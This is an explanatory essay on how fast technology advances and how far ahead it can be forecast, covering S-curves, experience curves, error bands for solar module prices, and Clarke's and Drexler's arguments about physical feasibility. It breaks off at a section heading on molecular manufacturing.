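# How fast technology advances, and how far ahead its future can be foreseen

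## What it means to foresee a civilisation's technology

Technology forecasting is the attempt to say in advance what machines and techniques people will have, how well these will perform and how widely people will use them. Firms and governments mostly forecast the next few years or decades. It is much harder to forecast what a whole civilisation will be able to do a century or two from now. *Technology over the long run* (Our World in Data, 2023) points out that many people lived to see both the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903, which lasted less than a minute, and two astronauts landing on the Moon in 1969.

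People began asking this question fairly recently, because for most of history technology changed too slowly for anyone to notice. On Our World in Data's timeline, about 2.4 million years separate the first stone tools from the control of fire. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) repeats Robert Heilbroner's thesis that until about 1700 people, with very few exceptions, expected the future to be materially the same as the present. Forecasting became a profession later still. In 1945 the US Army Air Forces produced *Toward New Horizons*, a survey of where military technology was heading. In the 1950s and 1960s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds and moves towards agreement.

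Forecasts at the longest range should aim to foresee a civilisation's capability, meaning what it can do with its technology, whether or not it chooses to do it widely. Bostrom counts techniques, processes and institutions as technology, including double-entry bookkeeping, as well as machines. People often stop doing things they are able to do. Astronauts landed on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972 and then the landings stopped, while the aeroplane became ordinary transport.

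### Feasibility, timing and use

A forecast about a technology can concern its feasibility (whether it can work), its timing (when it will arrive) or its use (what people will do with it). Somebody in 1890 could have correctly predicted that people would fly but been wrong about the decade or, even with the right decade, about what aeroplanes would be for.

Judgements of feasibility can be wrong even about the very near future. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged the gas turbine impractical as an aircraft engine because it would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, when existing engines weighed little more than one. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower, as the economist Rosenberg recounts in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*. The committee had misjudged what engineers could do, which is easier to get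 wrong than the laws of physics.

Timing is a separate matter because a device that works can still take years to find a market. Roy Amara, who long headed the Institute for the Future, a think tank, remarked that people tend to overestimate what a new technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. Ridley's *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* dates the remark to the 1960s or 1970s, based on colleagues' accounts. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), a column on the economics of the remark, attributes the overestimate to frictions such as procurement, training and habit, and the underestimate to many firms' separate changes building on one another over decades.

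Digital music went through both phases. MP3 compression made recordings small enough to send over a network, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted music in that form, but nobody had yet worked out how to license it or collect payment. An observer looking at the lawsuits and falling revenues could reasonably have concluded that the technology was overrated. Over the next two decades, according to Digitopoly, streaming services changed how people make, find and pay for music.

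Use is probably the hardest of the three to foresee, even when the device is known to work. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first declined to patent the laser, saying that light waves had never mattered to communications. The best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once; the first to combine lasers with optical fibre, in 1988, carried 40,000. Guglielmo Marconi, who invented the radio, expected steamship companies, newspapers and navies to send private messages with it, and did not think of broadcasting. The lawyers' mistake is more forgivable than his, because a laser is of no particular use to a telephone company without optical fibre, so they would have had to foresee a second invention and its combination with the first.

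Rosenberg concedes that this evidence is anecdotal. A list of misses doesn't show how often people guess wrong, because there may be many technologies whose uses everybody guessed correctly. Still, the list includes the computer, the transistor, radio and the laser, and a forecaster who missed those would have missed much of the technology of the twentieth century.

Bostrom concludes from this gap between having a capability and using it that it may be easier to foresee which important capabilities a civilisation will eventually gain than what it will do with them. Physics limits which capabilities are possible, while laws, choices and accidents shape how they are used. His claim is about what is feasible in the long run and does not specify when a civilisation will gain these capabilities.

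### From first demonstration to mature use

Any statement about how fast technology moves needs a start date and an end date, and these are less obvious than the dates for flight suggest. Economists commonly follow Joseph Schumpeter, who in the 1930s separated invention, the first demonstration that a thing can work in principle, from innovation, its first practical, commercial use, and diffusion, its spread among the people, firms or countries that could use it.

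*Time for a Change*, Grübler's essay on how innovations spread, illustrates the scheme with nuclear power. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago demonstrated controlled fission in 1942. The plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which Grübler dates to 1958, generated electricity commercially. By the 1990s more than a hundred reactors supplied about a fifth of American electricity.

Nuclear power took sixteen years to develop if measured to the first commercial plant, and more than fifty if measured to the 1990s. Measuring one technology the first way and another the second way would produce differences in speed that come from the method. It therefore helps to define two points, first demonstration and mature use. The first demonstration is the first time anyone shows that a device or process works at all, however badly, such as the Wrights' flight of under a minute. Mature use is the stage at which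 a technology is widespread, reliable and improving only slowly. Dating maturity takes judgement, and two careful historians could differ by a decade.

Most inventions never reach mature use. During the nineteenth century, American inventors took out more than a thousand patents on devices to catch the sparks from wood-burning locomotives, which set fire to forests and towns. According to Grübler, none solved the problem. It ended when diesel and electric engines replaced steam. A collection of technologies that did reach mature use is therefore no guide to how likely a particular demonstration is to get there.

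Diffusion is also more than copying, because technologies usually change as they spread. In surveys that Rosenberg cites, around 80 percent of research and development spending went to improving existing products. This conflicts with Schumpeter's view, as Rosenberg reads him, that the successful innovator settles all the big uncertainties and leaves imitators with an easy task. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, contained 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a room more than 100 feet long. Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, saw no large market for computers at the time, and Rosenberg thinks he was not far wrong about computers in that form. Watson failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable they would become. A forecaster who judges a mature technology by its first demonstration will usually underestimate it.

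### The S-curve

Grübler finds the same broad pattern in the spread of canals, cars and even Cistercian monasteries: growth starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off at a ceiling. Drawn on a chart, this makes an S-curve. The usual formula for it is the logistic,

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

where the share is the fraction of the final level that the technology has reached in year t, t0 is the year in which it reaches half, and k sets how steep the curve is.

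A convenient measure of speed is the growth duration, the time a technology takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level. It follows from the formula by a little algebra. Rearranging gives

e^(−k(t − t0)) = (1 − share) / share

At a share of 0.1 the right-hand side equals 9, so t = t0 − ln(9)/k. At a share of 0.9 it equals 1/9, so t = t0 + ln(9)/k. The gap between the two dates is 2 ln(9)/k = ln(81)/k, or about 4.39/k.

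For the American canal network, Grübler gives a growth duration of 31 years and a midpoint of 1835, so the canals passed 10 percent of their final length around 1820 and 90 percent around 1850. Dividing 4.39 by 31 gives a k of about 0.14 per year. The ceiling Grübler estimates from the curve, about 4,000 miles, is close to the 4,053 miles open in 1851. Growth in the same essay's other cases took from a few years to two or three centuries.

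Exponential growth has no ceiling. The quantity rises by the same percentage every year, so each year's addition is larger than the last. An S-curve begins almost identically, but its percentage growth falls as it approaches its ceiling, and after the midpoint the yearly additions shrink too. The two are nearly impossible to tell apart in the early years, and forecasters do mistake one for the other. An exponential matching the canals' earliest growth, about 15 percent a year, would have reached the full 4,000 miles in 1835, when the S-curve had reached half that.

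The curve for canals fits closely, but it was fitted after the event. A forecaster in 1825 would have had to guess the ceiling, and the forecast depends mostly on that number. A capability can also keep growing after one of the technologies that serves it reaches its ceiling. Railways took over from canals and grew to roughly ten times their length, and surfaced roads grew to roughly a hundred times the length of the canals. A forecaster in 1850 who took the end of canal building for the end of growth in transport would therefore have been right about canals but wrong about transport.

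### Why a century differs from a decade

The horizon of a forecast is the number of years from the forecast to the date it concerns. Lengthening the horizon from 10 years to 100 or 200 does more than widen the margin of error.

A forecaster looking a century ahead never sees the result, and feedback is scarce even at ten years. For the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found little. Forecasters had written too vaguely, had seldom given probabilities and in many cases had no concrete plan to check the outcome. A forecast from 1964 promised "wide access" to a central data store at some time between 1971 and 1991, and whether it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Muehlhauser would prefer a series of experiments that test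 several forecasting methods on many precise questions, but each experiment would take at least ten years. A researcher might complete four of them, one after another, in a career, but none at a horizon of a century. The only century-long forecasts that anyone can check today come from people long dead, who had different data and methods.

The other difference is that most of the technologies in question do not yet exist. This hardly matters over ten years. Grübler cites an analysis of several hundred major innovations in which 15 to 40 years typically passed between invention and first commercial use. If that still holds, nearly everything that will come to market in the next decade has already been demonstrated, and the forecaster has to judge how far each known device will have progressed. Over a hundred years, the same figures leave much more room for unknown technologies. A device first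 demonstrated thirty years from now could wait another forty for its first commercial use and still have thirty left in which to spread, which is about the growth duration of the canals. Over two hundred years the whole sequence could run twice, with the second set of inventions building on the first. Our World in Data describes photography, radio, antibiotics and the internet as unimaginable to people a few generations earlier.

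Some things, though, can be easier to foresee further ahead. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose location an hour after setting out may be hard to guess, but who will predictably have arrived after five hours. Technology could be similar if physics allows a certain range of capabilities and civilisation keeps developing them. But nobody knows whether a century or two would be long enough to develop them all.

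People who take such horizons seriously disagree about what could replace the missing feedback. Trend forecasters hold that costs, performance and adoption have changed regularly enough, for long enough, that we can extrapolate their trends. Others start from physics, which they think can show what devices are possible long before anyone can build them, but not when anyone will. Sceptics answer that the course of technology depends on future discoveries, which nobody can know in advance.

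## The view that measured trends can be carried forward

Trend forecasters look for a quantity that people have recorded for many years, usually the price of one unit of something, and ask whether it has changed steadily enough to extend the trend. They do not try to guess what anyone will invent. Their favourite example is the solar panel. A watt of capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars (Farmer and Lafond, 2015, *How predictable is technological progress?*). Nobody in 1956 could have listed the inventions that would lower the price, yet from 1980 onwards it fell by about 10 percent a year on average.

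Prices can also be regular by staying roughly constant. After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890, and Farmer and Lafond report that more than a hundred minerals each changed in price by less than a factor of ten over a century. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, report that the vast majority of technologies, like coal, have roughly constant costs. A smaller group, which includes transistors, optical fibres and solar modules, gets cheaper by a roughly constant percentage every year for decades. They hold that a forecaster can predict costs in this smaller group without predicting the innovations that lower them.

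### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that aeroplanes became cheaper to build by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. As a formula,

cost = a × x^(−w)

where x is cumulative production (everything made so far), a is the cost of the first unit and w sets how fast the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so a w of 0.32 means a fall of 20 percent per doubling. Economists call this an experience curve or learning curve, and the percentage fall per doubling the learning rate.

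Moore's law began as a remark about computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later ran Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals, and the rate people usually quote is one doubling every two years. The general form applies to the cost of any technology:

cost = c0 × e^(μt)

Here c0 is the starting cost, t is the number of years since then, and μ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost. When a technology is improving, μ is negative. A μ of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 9.5 percent a year.

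If Moore's law is the full explanation, costs fall as time passes, however much anyone makes or spends. If Wright's law is, they fall because people make more of the product, or because of something that goes along with making more, such as larger factories and bigger research budgets. Government subsidies for early buyers of solar panels would therefore make panels cheaper for everyone under Wright's law, but not under Moore's.

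In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared Moore's and Wright's laws with four alternatives. The first, Goddard's law, ties cost to the current year's output, so that only economies of scale matter. The second is Wright's law with a one-year delay. The third combines Wright's law with Goddard's, and the fourth combines it with Moore's. The researchers gathered cost and production data for 62 technologies, covering 10 to 39 years each, and ran a hindcast. For each year in each series, they fitted each law to the earlier data only, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

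Wright's law gave the best forecasts by a small margin. Moore's law did almost as well but lost a little ground at long horizons, while Goddard's law did poorly at short ones. A combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. When a data series is short, fitting an extra parameter captures chance variations that won't recur. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much from one technology to another as from one law to another.

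The economist Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979 why the two leading laws should nearly tie. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, so that x = x0 × e^(rt), and cost follows Moore's law. Solving the first equation for t and putting the result into the second gives

cost = c0 × (x/x0)^(μ/r)

which is Wright's law with w = −μ/r. Solar modules fit this well. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate that the log cost fell by 0.121 a year while the log of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year. The ratio is 0.38, which is also the w they measure directly, and it corresponds to a 23 percent fall in cost per doubling.

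Lafond and colleagues then ran a hindcast on 51 technologies, using the true figures for later production in Wright's law, which a real forecaster would not have. Wright's law still predicted only slightly better than Moore's law. Cumulative production is a running total, so it smooths out good and bad years and rises almost as steadily as time passes. They also stress that nobody has established the direction of causation, since lower prices may themselves raise sales.

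Over twenty years, a forecaster can use either Moore's law or Wright's law, but over a century their forecasts differ widely. If cumulative solar production kept growing at 0.318 a year for a hundred years, it would double about 46 times and end up more than sixty trillion times larger, which is far more capacity than the sunlight reaching the Earth could ever power. Production has to level off long before that, and under Wright's law costs would then fall more slowly too. Ten more doublings, a thousandfold increase, would cut the cost of modules by 93 percent, whereas a century of Moore's law with a μ of −0.10 would cut it by a factor of 22,000. Way and colleagues cite some evidence that progress does not slow when a technology reaches its ceiling, but the hindcasts provide little evidence on this because Lafond and colleagues tested only technologies whose production was still growing.

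### A forecast with error bars

A single predicted price is of little use without some idea of how far off it may be. Farmer and Lafond supplied this by treating the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

In a random walk, the log cost changes each year by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage pushes solar prices up by 20 percent, the next forecast starts from the higher price. Most earlier work instead fitted a straight line to the points and treated departures from it as temporary, so the price was expected to return to the line after a bad year.

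To make a forecast, take the last m yearly changes in log cost, average them to estimate the drift, and extend that drift from the latest price. There are two sources of error. Fresh shocks keep arriving, and because they are independent their variances add, so over a horizon of T years they contribute T × K². The estimated drift is also a little wrong. It is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m, and since the same mistake recurs every year it grows in proportion to T, which gives a variance of T² × K²/m. Adding the two and dividing by K² gives nearly the whole formula:

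expected squared error, in units of K² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (T + T²/m)

The fraction in front is there because the forecaster doesn't know K either and has to estimate it from the same m changes. The fraction doubles the expected squared error when there are five changes and adds 7 percent when there are thirty-three.

The T²/m term exceeds the T term once the forecast horizon, T, is longer than the data record, m. With 33 years of data, most of the expected squared error in a 10-year forecast comes from random variation in future progress. In a 100-year forecast, three quarters of it comes from small errors in the measured rate of progress.

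Dividing every error by K also makes errors comparable across technologies as different as beer and memory chips, and Farmer and Lafond used this to test the formula. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, maize, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. For each of the 53, they took six years of prices at a time (m = 5) and forecast every later year on record, producing 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years. After rescaling, the errors from all technologies and horizons fell close to the single curve that the theory predicts.

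Farmer and Lafond had to adjust the theory to match the observed errors. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula gives, because shocks tend to persist from one year to the next. Farmer and Lafond therefore added a parameter, θ, which carries part of each shock into the following year, and found that a value of 0.63 matched the errors. But the average they measured in the individual series was only about 0.25, which the test rejected. So 0.63 looks partly like a correction factor, chosen to make the predicted errors as large as the observed ones. They say they cannot tell whether the model has the right form.

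A better argument for the trend view is that forecast errors shrank as the window of past data grew from 4 years to 16, about as fast as they should if each technology improves at a constant average rate. If rates of improvement had kept changing, the older prices would have misled the forecaster.

The hindcast is still somewhat easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at each complete series, which a forecaster in 1970 could not have done, so the test measures forecast errors only for technologies that did go on improving. Most of the data in all three hindcasts also come from one collection, the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which its compilers assembled from published work. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias, because the series come from the literature on experience curves and not from a representative sample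 of products. At horizons beyond 11 years, costs fell somewhat more slowly than forecast, which matters for anyone forecasting much further ahead, though there are fewer data at those horizons.

### Solar modules in 20 years and in 100

Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and noise, K, of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes in solar module prices up to 2013. The middle forecast for 2033, 20 years ahead, multiplies the 2013 price by e^(−2), which gives 11 cents a watt.

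The formula also gives the width of the band around that forecast. At T = 20, T + T²/m is 20 + 400/33, or 32.1. Multiplying by 32/30 and taking the square root gives 5.85, and multiplying by 0.15 gives a standard error of 0.88 in the log of the price. A 95 percent band extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or 1.72, which is a factor of e^1.72, or about 5.6, in the price. The price in 2033 should therefore lie between 2 cents and 62 cents.

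At T = 100, the same steps give 100 + 10,000/33 = 403, a standard error of 3.11, and a band that extends by a factor of about 440 in either direction.

| Horizon | Middle forecast per watt | 95% band, independent shocks | 95% band, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years (2033) | 11 cents | × or ÷ 5.6 | × or ÷ 10 |
| 100 years (2113) | 0.004 cents | × or ÷ 440 | × or ÷ 4,200 |

The last column uses the correlated shocks that Farmer and Lafond prefer, and it is the fairer of the two. Its forecasts for the price in 2113 range from about 16 cents a watt down to a figure too small to be meaningful. Even the middle forecast is hard to believe, because a 400-watt panel would cost a cent and a half, less than the glass in it.

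The hundred-year figures come from putting T = 100 into a formula tested mainly up to T = 20. Farmer and Lafond reran the test with every horizon their data allow, up to 73 years, and the results barely changed. But fitting requires six years of data, and only one of their series, American milk, which has 79 years, is longer than 40. Every forecast beyond 34 years is therefore about milk, for which the database records a measure of performance, not a price.

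The band also assumes that the drift and the size of the shocks stay the same for a hundred years, that the price has no floor, and that the trend never breaks. Any doubt about these assumptions makes the true uncertainty larger than a factor of 4,200. Farmer and Lafond mention long-run studies of computers in which improvement sped up over time, and suggest that Moore's law may hold only over spans of 50 years or less. The formula does at least widen the band as the horizon lengthens, so quoting only the middle forecast for 2113 leaves out most of the information the method gives about that year.

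### How the energy forecasts have fared

Trend forecasts look best when compared with the forecasts governments were using. Integrated assessment models, which combine economics with climate science and inform the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, require estimates of future solar power prices. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 percent a year and none reached 6 percent, but the cost actually fell by 15 percent a year. They report that a forecast made in 2010 with plain Wright's law was far more accurate than any projection by the modellers or the International Energy Agency.

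The projections were wrong partly because modellers had assumed minimum prices for solar and limits on how fast it could spread, and real prices fell below several of those minimums. The modellers did not intend their projections as forecasts, but policymakers needed estimates of future costs, and these were the ones they had.

Way and colleagues then made their own forecasts, using a version of Wright's law with error bars like Farmer and Lafond's. The forecasts depend on how much of each technology people build. If the world replaces fossil fuels by about 2050, solar electricity should cost between $2 and $40 per megawatt-hour that year, with 95 percent confidence. The upper end of this thirty-year forecast is twenty times the lower end, even though solar power is one of the best-recorded technologies.

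Four years is too short to judge a forecast for 2050, but the 2013 forecast for solar modules is now thirteen years old. Its middle value for 2026 is 22 cents a watt in 2013 dollars. According to *Solar Panel Prices 2026* (Fazal, 2026), modules cost 11 cents a watt in China, 14 to 25 cents in India and 30 cents in the United States in September 2026. In 2013 dollars, these prices are roughly a quarter lower, so Chinese modules are much cheaper than the middle forecast, though inside the band, and American ones are close to it. Trade policy accounts for a good deal of the American price. According to *Price of US solar module imports up more than 40%* (Casey, 2026), the median price of imported modules has risen by more than 40 percent since new tariffs took effect. Prices reflect tariffs and gluts as well as technical progress, so a forecaster who extends a price trend is extending the effects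 of all three.

The average price of a lithium-ion battery pack rose 5 percent in 2026 to $117 per kilowatt-hour, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026), which draws on the research firm BloombergNEF's yearly survey. This was only the second rise since the survey began in 2010, and BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) reports that packs still cost 92 percent less in real terms than in 2010. That is an average fall of about 15 percent a year, faster than the roughly 10 percent that Way and colleagues gave for solar, wind and batteries.

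One year of rising prices is weak evidence against the trend. With solar's drift of −0.10 and noise of 0.15, a price should rise in about one year out of four. Battery prices have risen twice in sixteen years.

Wind is a harder case for trend forecasters. Way and colleagues objected to the minimum prices in other models, said they knew of no evidence for them, and used none. In 2025, Baumgärtner and Farmer, from the same Oxford group, projected that the cost of wind power would approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar would keep falling to between $3 and $15 in 2050. *Agent-Based Macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* (Youngman, Lopes Alves and colleagues, 2026) uses these ranges. The group probably has good reasons for the change, but the wind series looked like a steady exponential in 2022 and the same researchers read it differently three years later, which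 is a reason for caution about extending such a line to 2100.

Forecasts of production have been less accurate than forecasts of cost. Farmer and Lafond noted that if solar energy kept growing at the same rate, it would supply 20 percent of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In 2026, it supplies only a small fraction of that. They had warned that production was more likely than cost to deviate from an exponential trend, and they gave no error bars for their production forecast. Because Wright's law predicts cost from production, a long-range cost forecast that uses it also depends on this less reliable production forecast.

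### Technologies with a short record

Solar modules have decades of price history, but for a young technology the forecaster has to borrow a learning rate from elsewhere and decide which past production counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) shows how much depends on that decision, using the example of electrolysers, which split water into hydrogen and oxygen with electricity.

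The two main commercial types of electrolyser are alkaline, an older design long used by chemical plants to make chlorine, and proton exchange membrane (PEM), a newer design that needs platinum and iridium. The world has about 24 gigawatts of electrolysers, nearly all of them alkaline and only about 1 gigawatt PEM. Atouife and Jenkins assume a constant learning rate of 20 percent and ask what it would take to bring the PEM stack, the core of the machine, from $600 per kilowatt to $300.

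If cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of the total built, halving it takes about 3.1 doublings, or 8.6 times the starting total. If makers of the two types learn from each other, the starting total is 24 gigawatts, and the world must build up to around 200 and spend some $60 billion on stacks. If PEM makers learn only from PEM, the total starts at 1 gigawatt and must reach about 9, at a cost of about $3 billion. Reaching a more ambitious target of $100 per kilowatt would cost more than $890 billion with shared learning and $41 billion without.

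Both assumptions are defensible. The materials and manufacturing steps differ, which favours separate curves, but suppliers and engineers may carry know-how across. Atouife and Jenkins add other uncertainties, such as whether Chinese and Western manufacturers learn from each other, and whether the costs of designing and building a plant fall everywhere at once or only where people build plants. In their American case, these choices together change the cost of hydrogen by about 75 cents a kilogram, when hydrogen from natural gas costs about a dollar. They sensibly recommend running several models side by side, but this leaves the forecaster with a spread of answers and no hindcast to weight them by.

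The error formula does not include this uncertainty, because someone must decide whether the trend belongs to "electrolysers" or "PEM electrolysers" before using it. The problem probably gets worse over long horizons, because technologies split into variants and merge with others, and what looks like one product in 2026 may have several descendants by 2100.

### Only what already has a price

Way and colleagues say their methods cannot work where historical data are missing. They suggest using expert judgement there, but note that extending past data has been more reliable than experts in retrospective comparisons. They would prefer to forecast costs from first principles but consider that impossible at present.

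A trend can be carried forward only for a technology that already has a cost record, which limits a century-long forecast. In the list of 53 technologies, the five that improved fastest are DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes, with costs falling by between 30 and 57 percent a year. The next fastest is polyester fibre, at about 11 percent. None of the leading five was on sale in 1926. A forecaster in that year with perfect records and the right formula could have said something useful about aluminium and milk, but would have had no cost data for the five technologies that went on to improve fastest.

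A forecaster can avoid some of this difficulty by tracking a function instead of a device. Forecasters can trace the cost of a calculation back through vacuum tubes and mechanical calculators to clerks with pencils, and Ray Kurzweil and others have extended such series across several generations of machine. Falling costs are also some evidence of capability, because people can do at scale what they can do cheaply. But this works only if someone already performs the function and knows it is worth measuring. In 1926 nobody was reading DNA, and biologists did not yet know that genes are made of it, so there was no cost to track.

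## The view that physics shows what is possible, though not when

People who hold this second view think that known physics can show which capabilities a civilisation could eventually have, long before anyone can build the machines, though they don't claim it shows when. Forecasters can ask what physics allows even when they have no prices to work from. In 1926 spaceflight had no cost trend to extend, because nobody sold trips into space, but a handful of engineers already knew that a rocket could leave the Earth.

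### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described two ways of misjudging what is possible in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). Two 2017 blog posts by Fabius Maximus, *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* and *Arthur C. Clarke*, contain abridged versions of the two chapters.

Clarke calls it a failure of nerve when a forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see the conclusion that must follow from them. Early in the twentieth century, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air. George Cayley and others had already published the basic facts of aeronautics, and the Wright brothers were putting a petrol engine on wings at about the same time. When Newcomb heard of their success, he conceded that flying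 machines might be marginally possible but doubted that one could ever lift a passenger as well as a pilot.

A failure of imagination happens when the forecaster handles the available facts correctly, but vital facts are still undiscovered and the forecaster doesn't admit that they might exist. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote of the stars that "we can never know anything of their chemical or mineralogical structure". Astronomers later proved him wrong with the spectroscope, which spreads starlight into its colours, where each chemical element leaves its own pattern of lines. Clarke doesn't blame Comte, because he thinks nobody in 1835 could have imagined the instrument.

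A forecaster can overcome a failure of nerve by doing the calculation and believing the answer. This does not work for a failure of imagination, because the missing facts have not been discovered yet.

Clarke also formulated three laws. The first is that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, while one who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. The second is that people can discover the limits of the possible only by venturing a little way past them into the impossible. The third and most famous is that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic."

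The asymmetry in Clarke's first law makes sense, because a scientist can show that something is possible with one working design, whereas showing that it is impossible requires ruling out every design, including those nobody has thought of. But Clarke chose cases in which the sceptics lost. Physicists have rejected perpetual motion machines for well over a century and have been right every time. Clarke's law fits rejections based on engineering judgement much better than those based on the second law of thermodynamics.

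### A Moon rocket on paper

The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the standard example of a correct judgement of feasibility in 1903. A rocket moves forward by throwing propellant backward. If it has mass m and throws out a small mass dm at exhaust speed v, conservation of momentum requires its own speed to rise by v × dm/m. Adding up these small gains while the rocket burns its propellant gives

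gain in speed = v × ln(starting mass / final mass)

A rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres a second to escape the Earth, and burning kerosene with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 3 kilometres a second. The rocket must therefore start out e^(11.2/3), or about 42, times as heavy as it ends up, before allowing for air resistance and the speed lost to gravity during the burn. A single-stage rocket would have to be nearly 98 percent propellant, which leaves almost nothing for tanks and engines. A rocket with three stages, each dropped when empty, is much easier to build. Each stage adds a third of the speed, so the rocket must be about 3.5 times as heavy at the start of each burn as at the end, and the three ratios multiply to about 42.

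The answer depends heavily on the exhaust speed, which engineers can measure on the ground. Goddard (1919) found that an ordinary powder rocket turned only 2 percent of its powder's heat into motion and threw out its gases at about 1,000 feet a second. At that speed, the equation requires a starting mass about nine million billion times the final mass. If all the powder's heat went into moving the exhaust, the exhaust would be seven times as fast and the ratio would be about 180. Engineers could therefore also see from the equation that they should improve the exhaust speed.

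In 1926, Professor A. W. Bickerton judged the "foolish idea of shooting at the moon" basically impossible because explosives held too little energy. A gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to reach the escape speed of seven miles a second, but a gram of nitroglycerin, the most violent explosive he knew of, holds less than 1,500. The explosive therefore has less than a tenth of the energy it would need to escape the Earth, even with nothing to carry.

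Bickerton's arithmetic is right. Seven miles a second is 11,265 metres a second, and half the square of that is 63.5 million joules per kilogram, or 15,180 calories per gram. Clarke identifies two mistakes in the reasoning. One is choosing a fuel for its explosive violence when a rocket needs energy, since kerosene with liquid oxygen holds much more energy for its weight than nitroglycerin does. The worse mistake is assuming that the fuel has to escape too. A rocket can burn all of it close to the Earth, so long as the energy goes into the payload. By Clarke's account, Bickerton's figures show only that a rocket needs at least ten pounds of nitroglycerin for each pound it sends away.

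The true figure is higher than ten, because a rocket also has to accelerate the propellant it hasn't burnt yet. If all of nitroglycerin's 1,500 calories went into the exhaust, it would leave at about 3.5 kilometres a second, and Tsiolkovsky's equation gives a starting mass 24 times the final mass. Engineers can build a rocket that big. Fabius Maximus notes that Bickerton had a space gun in mind, but the argument would still fail, because a gun leaves its explosive on the ground. Thirty-three years after Bickerton made his argument, a Soviet rocket that burnt several hundred tons of kerosene and liquid oxygen sent half a ton to the Moon.

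The Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell did a much longer calculation in 1941 and concluded that a round trip to the Moon would need a million tons at take-off for each pound of payload. Clarke puts the real figure at very roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was sound, but he assumed a wasteful route and such gentle acceleration that the rocket used most of its fuel holding itself up against gravity. He then wrongly treated the result as true of any design.

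### Exploratory engineering

The American engineer Eric Drexler turned this kind of reasoning into a method called exploratory engineering. In a passage reproduced in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he defines it as a design process for understanding "a subset of the potential capabilities of future levels of technology". It resembles the first stage of ordinary engineering, in which designers sketch a product and check that it could work before making it. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* explains that exploratory designers stop at learning what some future manufacturing process could make.

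Drexler's example is rockets. In the early twentieth century nobody had the metalworking skill or engineering experience to build a large spacecraft, but physicists understood rocket propulsion well, and engineers could estimate how strong and heavy a large aluminium structure would be. Those who did the calculations were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

Because nobody can test the designs, the method depends on strict rules for rejecting them. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler rejects any device that would violate the second law of thermodynamics or would need a material stronger than those that accepted physics already describes. Phoenix quotes these rules in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, a defence of the method.

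The other safeguard is a wide design margin. A company that builds a bridge pays for every extra ton of steel, so its engineers test the steel and design fairly close to what it can bear. Exploratory engineers can't run tests, but they aren't paying to build anything either, so they can assume the worst about every number they're unsure of and accept a clumsier machine. Somebody who doubted in 1910 that kerosene would give an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second could have assumed 2.5. The mass ratio would rise from 42 to about 88 and the rocket would need perhaps four stages instead of three, but it would still work, so the conclusion that such a rocket is possible does not depend on the exact exhaust speed.

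*Theoretical Applied Science*, another defence of the method, adds that later discoveries would not overturn such designs, because the designs rest on thoroughly tested theories. It claims that these machines are possible but does not predict that they will be built.

Drexler's modest aim for the method is to find "lower bounds to the performance achievable" with devices that physics permits. A future civilisation with the right tools could do at least this well, and possibly much better. The method doesn't show that anyone can get from today's tools to the ones needed to build such devices, and the bound is only as reliable as the parts the designer has worked out.

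### Molecular manufacturing as a test of the method

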